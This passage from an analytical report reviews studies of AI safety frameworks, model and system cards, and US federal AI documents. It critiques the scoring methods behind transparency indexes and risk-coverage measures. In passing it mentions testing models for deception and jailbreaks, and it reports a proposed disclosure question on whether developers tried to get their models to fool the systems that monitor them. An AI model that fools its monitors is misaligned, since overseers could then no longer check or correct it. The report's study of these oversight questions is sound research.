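Nothing comparable has happened with the search for unknown risks. OpenAI mentions "structured processes" for identifying risks, but the ones it describes lead to the four categories in the EU Code. Zhu found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework drops a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards, and that Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't mention the change.

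The leading companies have weakened their promises to pause since Stelling and colleagues measured that gap, so it is now wider.

The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but Anthropic has moved those on security audits from its main policy to a separate compliance document. Zhu reports four versions of that document between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't check it against the earlier versions.

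The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary now oversees these risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI promises a public changelog within 30 days. Consulting outside experts remains optional, since OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" their input. SaferAI would probably mark OpenAI down for leaving this to its own discretion. However, the published text is a summary of the framework that OpenAI prepares under the EU Code, and the version available to the AI Office may be firmer.

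## What studies of model cards and system cards have found

Model cards and system cards report results rather than the promises found in safety frameworks, so a typical gap in a card is a test the company didn't report, or reported too briefly for readers to judge the conclusion. A card can also serve as the transparency report that California law now requires.

### The original template

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The template became widely used after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it.

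The template is a convenient reference list because researchers only have to check which sections developers filled in. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) checked about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of documentation for testing programs that write cards, reports that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

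In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej compiled 43 ethical requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines. The original model card template covers 20 of them, so a developer could fill in all nine sections and still omit most of the requirements. The researchers then read ten cards from Hugging Face, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models popular in early 2025.

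Together, the ten cards address 15 of the 43 requirements and omit 28 (65%). They omit a smaller share of the original template, 8 of 20 requirements (40%). All ten describe the quality of the data, training process or results. None explains how users can get reasons for a model's output, how a person can override it, or how the developer checked the data for bias.

Even if the ten cards were a random sample from a large collection, a topic missing from all ten could appear in up to 26% of the collection, at 95% confidence. Some of the missing topics may also be ones that don't apply to the model. For example, one requirement is to explain how the developer logs users' interactions with the model, which is relevant only if the model sends usage data back to the developer.

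### Automated scores

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) introduces a list that suits newer models better. The list draws on the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and gives the most weight to safety.

| Section | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Deception, hallucinations, jailbreaks |
| Critical risk | 20% | Weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
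| Model details | 15% | Architecture, version |
| Model data | 15% | Training data and its processing |
| Intended use | 10% | Users, uses outside the model's scope |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Formats, length limits |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

Mamirov and colleagues rated each topic as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". They first applied these levels to 100 Hugging Face cards, using a simpler list of 11 categories. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's inner workings. The paper states that coverage of safety-critical categories often falls below 50%, but interpretability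 is the only category below 50% among those with figures in the text.

A search for section headings would fail on the 100 cards because they contain 947 different section names, and information about how to use the model appears under 97 of them.

Mamirov and colleagues automated the scoring for the full list of topics. A search engine collects public documents about a model, three language models rate each topic, and the majority rating is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while smaller developers scored between 40% and 65%.

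The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics is worth four points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. Red-teaming results are worth one point, so they would rank below these three topics even if every developer omitted them.

The majority vote is the only check on the ratings, since the paper reports no comparison with human scores. If each model were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But the vote can't recover a passage that the shared search missed. With three possible ratings, the models can also give three different answers, and the paper gives no rule for that case. The number of topics they rated is also unclear, because the text refers to 23 and the table lists 36.

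xAI's score shows why human checks matter. The company got about 80% here but only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two lists have different weights, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the index gave xAI no points for disclosing risks or the model's safeguards. xAI may have published more in the meantime, since the index scored Grok 3 and the Atlas also drew on the card for Grok 4.1. The automated ratings may also be too generous. A person could find out by reading the passages behind xAI's "detailed" ratings.

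### A transparency score over time

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for the 2025 index. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from model cards and other public documents.

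Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies then had a week to send a first response. On average, they clarified, corrected or added information on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. The average company had about 69 zeros before this exchange, which removed about one in seven of them. Some of the removed zeros were real gaps that the company filled by publishing new information, so not all of them were scoring errors.

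Wan and colleagues also measured how much their own readers, who were experienced researchers with a precise list of indicators, had overlooked. They had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources for the six companies that didn't submit reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the readers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found on 8. Some of the extra information wouldn't have changed a score, and the agent also returned passages that only looked relevant.

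The average score was 40.7. IBM scored highest, at 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, at 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but Stanford University (2025) cautioned in its announcement that the criteria had changed, so the drop in 2025 may not mean that companies became much less open.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55 new ones. They also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

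Suppose a company publishes the same information in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, it meets 58 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, it meets 58% of the 45 indicators that the researchers kept or adapted, which gives 26 points, and 27% of the 55 new ones, which gives 15. Its score falls from 58 to 41.

The companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new to the index, and all three scored below average. Comparing only the companies scored in both years avoids this problem, but not that of the changed list. Wan and colleagues name six companies whose scores fell, by 15.5 points on average. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but it had submitted a report in 2024 and didn't in 2025. Meta submitted a report in both years, and its score still fell by 29 points.

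Comparing individual facts is more reliable. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a loss of information whichever list of indicators is used. To measure the overall trend, the researchers would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators.

### Enough detail to judge a safety test

In the 2025 index, companies also disclosed less as the questions became more specific. The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned each point.

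| What the company discloses | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the ones it worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes results that help sell its model. Far fewer publish results on risks, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI report how well their safeguards work. Five companies name the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, but a company earns the point for this just by naming them, so readers may not be able to see what those parties found.

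#### Tests for chemical and biological risks

A more demanding checklist exists for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A reader should be able to learn, among other things:

- what danger the test is relevant to, and which result would cause concern
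- how many questions it has, with an example
- which version of the model the company tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- how the company tried to bring out the model's best performance
- how human experts do on the same test
- what evidence would show that the company's conclusion is wrong

The criterion on safeguards is important because a model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. A company can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the card. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a card can score well even if the tests are poor.

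In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist they had helped write to three cards from 2025. They chose the cards partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' cards would probably have scored lower. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the card independently, then all three settled the differences and invited the company to object.

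OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. The best reporting from all three cards combined would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria. No card met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing how the company brought out the model's best performance, and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong.

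The same cards look much better by a looser standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on these risks and Google DeepMind with a "moderate" one. Anthropic still ranks above Google DeepMind, but a card that met fewer than half of the criteria for every test counts as highly detailed.

Missing details can change what readers conclude. In its card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the test's developer, later used a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state in the card which version it had used, but it didn't warn that the easier version might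 hide an improvement.

Google DeepMind's chart showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models but did not compare it with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

#### Test settings across thousands of models

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models from cards, leaderboards and other sources. They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same thing, the outside party recorded the settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none.

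These figures come from a shared database, so some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them from the original document. But the settings matter, because when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers can seldom make this comparison, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs.

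#### Models used inside the company

Cards usually describe the model the public can use, but companies also use their strongest models internally, for example to write code and train other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions about this internal use, grouped under capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The questions include how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get its models to fool the systems that monitor them.

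Charnock and colleagues didn't score any cards, so their list doesn't show how common these gaps are. The public statements they quote are general. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which doesn't answer any of those three questions. Charnock and colleagues accept that detailed answers could reveal business secrets or help attackers, and suggest giving the public a summary and regulators or auditors the rest.

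### Information in another document

An analyst who reads only the card may wrongly report information as missing when the developer has published it elsewhere. All ten cards in *Model Cards Revisited* refer to further documentation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of iBOT, an image model whose design is in a research paper, training settings are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and licence is on Hugging Face.

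The comparison between people and the AI agent in the 2025 index suggests that people miss the most information about how models are used and monitored after release. That information is scattered, and the agent found more of it than the human readers had on 3 to 14 indicators per company. The agent found little that people had missed about training data and computing power, which Wan and colleagues think companies mostly describe in a few long documents.

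Analysts who read only the original system card will also miss anything added later. For example, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations, which Wan and colleagues cite as a case of OpenAI disclosing more than Anthropic about effects on mental health. Updates can make old figures misleading too. In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare the new results directly with scores from earlier system cards, because its tests and grading methods change over time.

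A score can also depend on when a document was published. Google isn't one of the four companies that received a point for risk results in the 2025 index, although its Gemini 2.5 Pro card contains some. This may be because the card was late. The indicator requires companies to publish the results when they release the model, but the card is dated June 27, 2025, and the index covers models that were already flagships in May.

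A document's name doesn't reliably indicate its contents. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft publishes much of the information found in system cards in its "Transparency Notes", while Meta has 22 "system cards" that mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram rank content. A collection of everything called a system card would therefore include Meta's explanation of its news feed but omit Microsoft's notes on Copilot.

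Analysts can avoid most of these errors by following the card's links to the developer's other documents, collecting updates up to a cut-off date, and recording where they found each item. They can then report items missing only from the card separately from those missing from all the documents.

### Headings with little behind them

An analysis can also overstate coverage by counting a topic as covered because the card has a section on it. *Model Cards Revisited* reports that the cards largely omit detailed discussions of risk, and that even the praised ones lack comprehensive assessments. Yet in its table, six of the ten cards get credit for having one, so a reader of the table alone would think risk assessment was one of the better-covered topics.

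The three levels in *AI Transparency Atlas* should help with this, but the paper doesn't state how many points a topic earns for being mentioned without explanation. If it earns half, a card that mentions every topic and explains none would score 50%, higher than some of the smaller developers scored.

A section can also be long and detailed but cover only part of the topic in its heading. The November 2025 edition of *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has a row for "Biosecurity & Chemical Risk". Anthropic's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes several biological tests but notes that the company ran no evaluations for chemical risk, a gap that a single score for the row would hide.

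Readers may learn little even from a reported test result. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but no example question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. One sample question, with dangerous details removed, would make the score much easier to interpret.

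When Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft cards from the same documents, the drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence in the documents. Agreement between automated readers can therefore reflect thin documentation. A better safeguard is to give full credit only for passages with details specific to the model, such as a named test, a result or a known failure. A warning that "the model may produce biased output" wouldn't qualify, because it would be equally true of almost any other model.

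## What studies of laws and guidelines have found

Researchers compared AI ethics guidelines before companies had safety frameworks. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They coded the texts by hand and grouped related terms, such as "explainability" and "interpretability", into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Only 14 documents mentioned sustainability, 13 mentioned dignity, and 6 mentioned solidarity, mostly in connection with jobs.

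Jobin and her colleagues took their list of principles from the guidelines themselves. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff read 22 major guidelines and also checked them for topics raised in the wider debate. About 80% of the guidelines covered accountability, privacy and fairness. Few discussed political abuse such as automated propaganda, the lack of diversity among AI researchers, or the hidden social and ecological harms of AI.

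These counts show which topics the guidelines covered, but little about how they covered them. Jobin and her colleagues warned that documents naming the same principle often differed on what it meant and how to put it into practice. Researchers who later studied laws have therefore tried to measure how much detail the laws give on a topic, as well as whether they mention it.

### How US federal documents cover 24 risks

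Hung and colleagues published the largest such study in September 2026. They analyzed the 684 US federal documents in the AGORA archive whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They took their scores for 24 risks and 14 economic sectors from the MIT map, whose makers tested the language model on only six documents. The scores run from 1 (no coverage) to 3 (good coverage).

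A sector can score a 3 with a few dedicated sentences, while a risk typically needs a paragraph, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

In the table, breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those that score 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
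| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Centralization of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
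| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it give it more than minimal coverage. Toxic content comes closest to half, although few documents mention it. Many documents mention competition between AI developers or states but give little detail.

The least covered risks in the federal documents are AI welfare, interactions between several AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, and the centralization of power. MIT lists the same four as the least covered in the whole archive, but this is weak confirmation because the federal documents make up most of the archive and the same method produced both results.

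Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid some of these subjects because they involve disputes about values and distribution, and others because they are new and technically difficult. They also caution that depth is unstable for risks that few documents cover. If one more of the nine documents on multi-agent risks had scored a 3, depth for those risks would have doubled to 22%.

### The expert ratings

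To judge which omissions matter, Hung and colleagues used expert ratings of each sector's vulnerability to each risk. The ratings came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which participants saw each other's answers only anonymously. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated vulnerability from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable").

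The 272 experts rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. They may be more worried than other specialists, since some nominated themselves for the study.

The same survey asked experts how severe each risk would be over the next five years. Hung and colleagues didn't use these answers, but comparing them with the document counts suggests that the centralization of power is the most neglected of the risks that experts consider most severe. Experts gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, nearly the same as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and cyberattacks and weapons, which each scored 3.49. Only 21 federal documents mention it, compared with 123 for dangerous capabilities and 112 for cyberattacks and weapons.

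The survey is of no use for AI welfare because Saeri and colleagues defined harm, sectors and other affected parties entirely in terms of people and their institutions, and experts struggled to apply the questions to AI systems. The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

### Two divergence scores

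Hung and colleagues combined the ratings and the documents into two scores. They first converted the median vulnerability rating *v* to a scale from 0 to 1:

*V* = (*v* − 1) / 4.

They then calculated the sector share *S*, which is the share of documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. The attention divergence is the difference:

attention divergence = *V* − *S*.

A positive result means that the sector gets less attention than its rating would suggest. The integrated governance divergence also takes account of depth. Let *D* be the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that provide good coverage. Then

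*D*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D*

integrated governance divergence = *V* − √(*S* × *D*′).

Without the 0.1, a sector that many documents mention but none covers well would score zero. Taking the square root of *S* × *D*′ gives higher scores to sectors that are covered both often and in detail.

Suppose 100 documents mention fraud. The following numbers are invented:

| | Finance | National security |
|---|---|---|
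| Documents on fraud that mention the sector | 25 | 64 |
| Of these, documents with good coverage | 10 | 16 |
| Experts' rating | 5, so *V* = 1 | 5, so *V* = 1 |
| Attention divergence | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| *D*′ | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 |
| Integrated governance divergence | 1 − √(0.25 × 0.46) = 0.66 | 1 − √(0.64 × 0.325) = 0.54 |

Taking depth into account reduces the mismatch for finance and increases it for national security. This happens whenever *D*′ is above *S* for one sector and below it for the other. A sector that documents rarely mention can therefore look better covered under the second score, even if most mentions are brief.

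Each sector has 24 divergences, one for each risk. To get a single score for the sector, Hung and colleagues squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root:

sector score = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₄²) / 24].

Squaring gives extra weight to large mismatches. With two risks, divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, while 0.8 and 0 give 0.57, although both pairs average 0.4.

Squaring also removes the minus signs, so a sector that receives 0.4 too little attention on every risk gets the same score as one that receives 0.4 too much. To find the direction of a mismatch, readers have to look at the individual divergences or compare the sector's average rating with its average coverage.

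### Finance and the other sectors

Finance has the largest mismatch between vulnerability and coverage. Experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention it.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 | 57% | 41% |
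| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Management and administrative services | 36 | 5% | 0% |

The problem for finance is mostly that far fewer documents mention it than mention health care or scientific services. The documents that do mention it are about as detailed. Health care and finance have the two highest integrated scores. Public administration has one of the smallest mismatches on the breadth-only score, since more than half the documents mention it and experts consider it less vulnerable to most risks.

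Finance stayed first on the breadth-only score when Hung and colleagues left out AI welfare. Lowering the constant in *D*′ from 0.1 to 0.05 swapped health care and national security in the integrated ranking but changed little else there. These checks are reassuring about the formulas, but they don't test whether the language model read the documents correctly.

One of the study's examples also depends on the comparison used. Only 20% of the documents on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation mention finance, although experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to them. That is still higher than the 14% of all documents that mention finance, so legislators do seem to connect the sector with these risks, even if less often than experts might want. The pattern is reversed for national security, which appears in 61% of all documents but only 44% of those on false or misleading information,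 a risk to which experts consider it highly vulnerable.

The 20% figure for fraud may also be mislabeled, because the appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons under each other's headings. This may be only a printing error. But if the language model received the definitions that way, the 20% could be the share of documents on cyberattacks and weapons that mention finance, and the counts for the two risks might need to be swapped.

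#### Why most divergences are positive

The formula produces a positive divergence for most pairs of risk and sector. Even a middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so half of the documents on a risk would have to mention the sector for the attention divergence to fall to zero. With a rating of 5, all of them would have to. According to the study's counts, the average document mentions only 3.9 of the 14 sectors, or 28%. A law about military procurement, for example, does not need to cover restaurants, hospitals and banks.

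Hung and colleagues point this out and say full coverage isn't the goal. They describe the scores as a relative ranking of sectors because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents have no common unit. Dividing the rating by 5, for example, would turn a 3 into 0.6 and make the divergence larger without any change in the law. A reader can conclude that finance has a larger mismatch than public administration, but not that federal policy is missing 75% of what finance needs.

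Even the ranking should be read with some caution. All 24 risks count equally, so the nine documents on multi-agent risks influence a sector's score as much as the 332 on security weaknesses. A single document can change a sector's share for multi-agent risks by 11 percentage points. A document also counts as covering a risk in a sector even if it mentions the two in unrelated passages. For example, a bill that discusses fraud against pensioners in one section and bank supervision in another would count towards the coverage of fraud in finance.

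### What the archive leaves out

Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that they limited the archive to documents that deal directly and substantively with AI because the list of older laws that might affect AI has no clear end. AGORA therefore excludes securities regulation, the ordinary law of negligence and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it would include federal guidance on applying that act to discriminatory AI.

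The limit matters a great deal for finance. Using AI to imitate a customer's voice and empty their bank account is fraud under laws that never mention AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused a loan to learn why, even when a model made the decision. None of these laws would raise the score for finance. Financial regulators may have written less about AI because they already had rules to apply.

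Existing regulation can make the mismatch look larger. One participant in the Delphi study justified the high rating for finance partly by citing its "regulatory exposure from AI system failures". If others reasoned the same way, strict regulation raised the sector's vulnerability rating while the archive excluded that regulation.

The same explanation may apply to the centralization of power, since competition law covers mergers and monopolies in every industry. It works less well for multi-agent risks or AI welfare, because much less older law covers them. Hung and colleagues accept that general laws may fill some of the gaps, but argue that finance and health care still deserve attention because AI creates problems those laws may not fully address, such as decisions that nobody can explain. To find out how far this is true of finance, a lawyer would have to check which of the 17 risks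 existing financial rules already cover.

#### Proposals and pieces of laws

The corpus includes bills that Congress never passed. Most documents in the archive are proposals, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the overwhelming majority as "hard law", which it defines as legally binding. A bill written as binding law binds nobody until legislators pass it. Hung and colleagues therefore say they measure "documentary attention", meaning what officials and legislators write about, rather than the rules in force.

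The way the archive counts enacted laws also favours national security. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, the archive has 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 are parts of the annual defence authorization acts, and the other 36 come from 19 laws. AGORA divides large packages into separate documents, so one defence act can count dozens of times, while a short law on a single subject counts once. Counting each act once would probably reduce national security's lead.

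Few of the enacted documents restrict AI systems. In the second part of its analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports that Congress mostly ordered studies, gave support, called for evaluations or brought people together. Very few set performance requirements. A researcher could repeat the breadth and depth calculation for enacted documents alone, but the results would mostly reflect defence policy.

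#### Other governments

Hung and colleagues left out state laws, including California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. This matters for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which only ten federal documents cover well, because American companies' binding duties to plan for severe risks come from the states.

Comparing countries using AGORA would be harder still. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* says that AGORA aims to include all proposed or enacted federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, but collects state and foreign documents as the opportunity arises. If few of its European documents mention a risk, the relevant ones may just not have been added yet.

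People have tagged many of the archive's documents by hand, which offers a way to check the language model's work. Their 77 codes include fields of application such as health care. To test the tags, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which works better than kappa for rare codes, but it was as low as 0.43 for some codes. Comparing the human tags for finance with the model's would show whether the model had missed many of the relevant documents.

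### Laws compared with company policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line without using language models, identified 314 specific risks and grouped them under 45 broader headings. They concluded that company policies name more risks than government policies. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 headings, while the EU and Chinese rules each covered 23, or 51%. The paper gives two different counts for the United States, 20 and 16.

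Most of the company documents were acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. The researchers left out safety frameworks because these guide a company's own decisions about releasing models. An acceptable use policy that bans weapons development therefore creates a duty for the customer but doesn't show that the company tests its models for the danger.

Part of the companies' lead comes from how the researchers chose the documents. They excluded Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because their policies were too general to add new risks. That exclusion is reasonable for compiling a list of risks, but it makes companies look more thorough than they are on average. The government documents also don't include general criminal law, which already prohibits many of the things companies ban, such as threats and fraud.

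Policies that cover the same heading can also differ in detail. The researchers found eleven specific kinds of harassment, including bullying, threats and publishing someone's private information, but no company named more than six of them.

A policy that covers more categories of risk isn't always better. DeepSeek's policies were the most comprehensive, partly because Chinese rules require companies to prevent content such as "subverting state power". The researchers regard some of these requirements as censorship. DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the risks in China's main regulation on generative AI, which suggests that companies readily copy a list of risks into their policies once it becomes law.

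One heading, the disempowerment of workers, appeared in no company policy. The only government document to include it was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which warned against uses that worsen job quality or increase surveillance of employees. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The finding fits with the low count for solidarity in the ethics guidelines and with the fact that only 36 of 684 federal documents mention inequality and declining job quality. These studies used different lists and readers, so the lack of attention to workers in documents about AI is probably real, though none of the studies covers general labour law.

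#### Scoring the EU AI Act against company frameworks

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on a discussion forum, scores 21 documents, including safety frameworks, on 29 risks in eight groups. A document gets 0 for not addressing a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

| Document | Alignment and control | Security and conflict | Human and societal risks | Economic and systemic risks |
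|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 | 0.5 | Not in the post | Not in the post |

Franklin concludes that companies write in detail about technical dangers and ignore problems they contribute to, such as job losses and the concentration of the AI market. The post contrasts this with regulation, but it gives no scores for the AI Act on economic or societal risks. The figures therefore show that the two frameworks cover these subjects thinly, but not that the Act covers them better.

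The scores also contradict the text. Franklin writes that no company document received a 3 on any risk. No company could then average more than 2.0 for a group of risks, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind are listed at 2.3. Either some company provisions received a 3 or the averages are wrong. Both companies would be ahead of the Act even at 2.0, so the order may be right, but the size of the lead is unreliable. Franklin published the reasons for the scores but reports no check by a second reader.

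The rubric influences the result, as it did in the two analyses of SB 53. A company can't fine itself, so a voluntary document can hardly earn a 3 through penalties. But the rubric also accepts audits and oversight bodies as enforcement, and a generous reader might give Anthropic credit for those. Safety frameworks are also meant to address severe risks from a company's strongest models, so it isn't surprising that they leave out job losses.

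The AI Act scores low on security partly because European law puts the detail on cyberattacks and weapons in a separate document, the Code of Practice. It would be fairer to score the Act and the Code together when comparing them with a company's framework, which contains both the general commitment and the details.

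## Whether missing text means missing practice

A company may run safety tests it never writes about, or skip tests it promised to run. Text analysis shows only what the company wrote, but regulators and customers usually care more about what it does.

### What readers can tell apart

| | The company does it | The company doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the documents** | Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports, and issued them in February and August 2026 | A framework promises an internal audit that nobody carries out |
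| **Not in the documents** | Z.ai has some safeguards for its internal use of AI, but no published framework | A company has no internal auditor and mentions none |

Public documents show whether a company has written down a safety practice, but usually not whether it follows that practice. A company may also have safeguards it hasn't published. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai for its internal safeguards in the 2026 index, but someone looking for a Z.ai framework would have found none.

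The main exception is a promise to publish something. Anyone can check whether Anthropic's Risk Reports exist, though not whether they are accurate.

How much silence reveals depends on how readily companies talk about a practice. Let *a* be the chance that a company with the practice writes about it, and *b* the chance that a company without it claims to have it. Silence then multiplies the odds that the company has the practice by

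(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose half of all companies have outside audits, 90% of those mention them, and 5% of the others falsely claim them. A company that doesn't mention audits then has about a 10% chance of having them. If only 20% of companies with a programme to catch spies mention it, and the other numbers stay the same, a company that doesn't mention one has a 46% chance of having one.

### Should silence count against a company?

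The case for scoring text at face value is that public commitments exist so that others can check them. A company can end an unwritten practice, even an excellent one, without anyone outside noticing. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can see when a company relaxes a stated risk limit, but can hardly examine a limit that is only implicit in its choice of safeguards. Giving credit for undisclosed practices would also reward companies for asking to be trusted.

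Companies have legitimate reasons to leave practices out of their policies. Publishing security details can help attackers, and detailed promises create legal exposure under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what counts as violating a framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to omit a practice it intends to continue. A missing duty may also be recorded elsewhere, such as in a compliance document or general employment law.

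These reasons justify some omissions better than others. Secrecy rarely requires a company to hide that a practice exists. For example, a company can disclose that it screens staff for spies without describing how. Legal caution explains why a company avoids a public commitment, but the company still hasn't made one. An analyst can therefore fairly score the missing commitment as zero, but needs other evidence to determine whether the company follows the practice.

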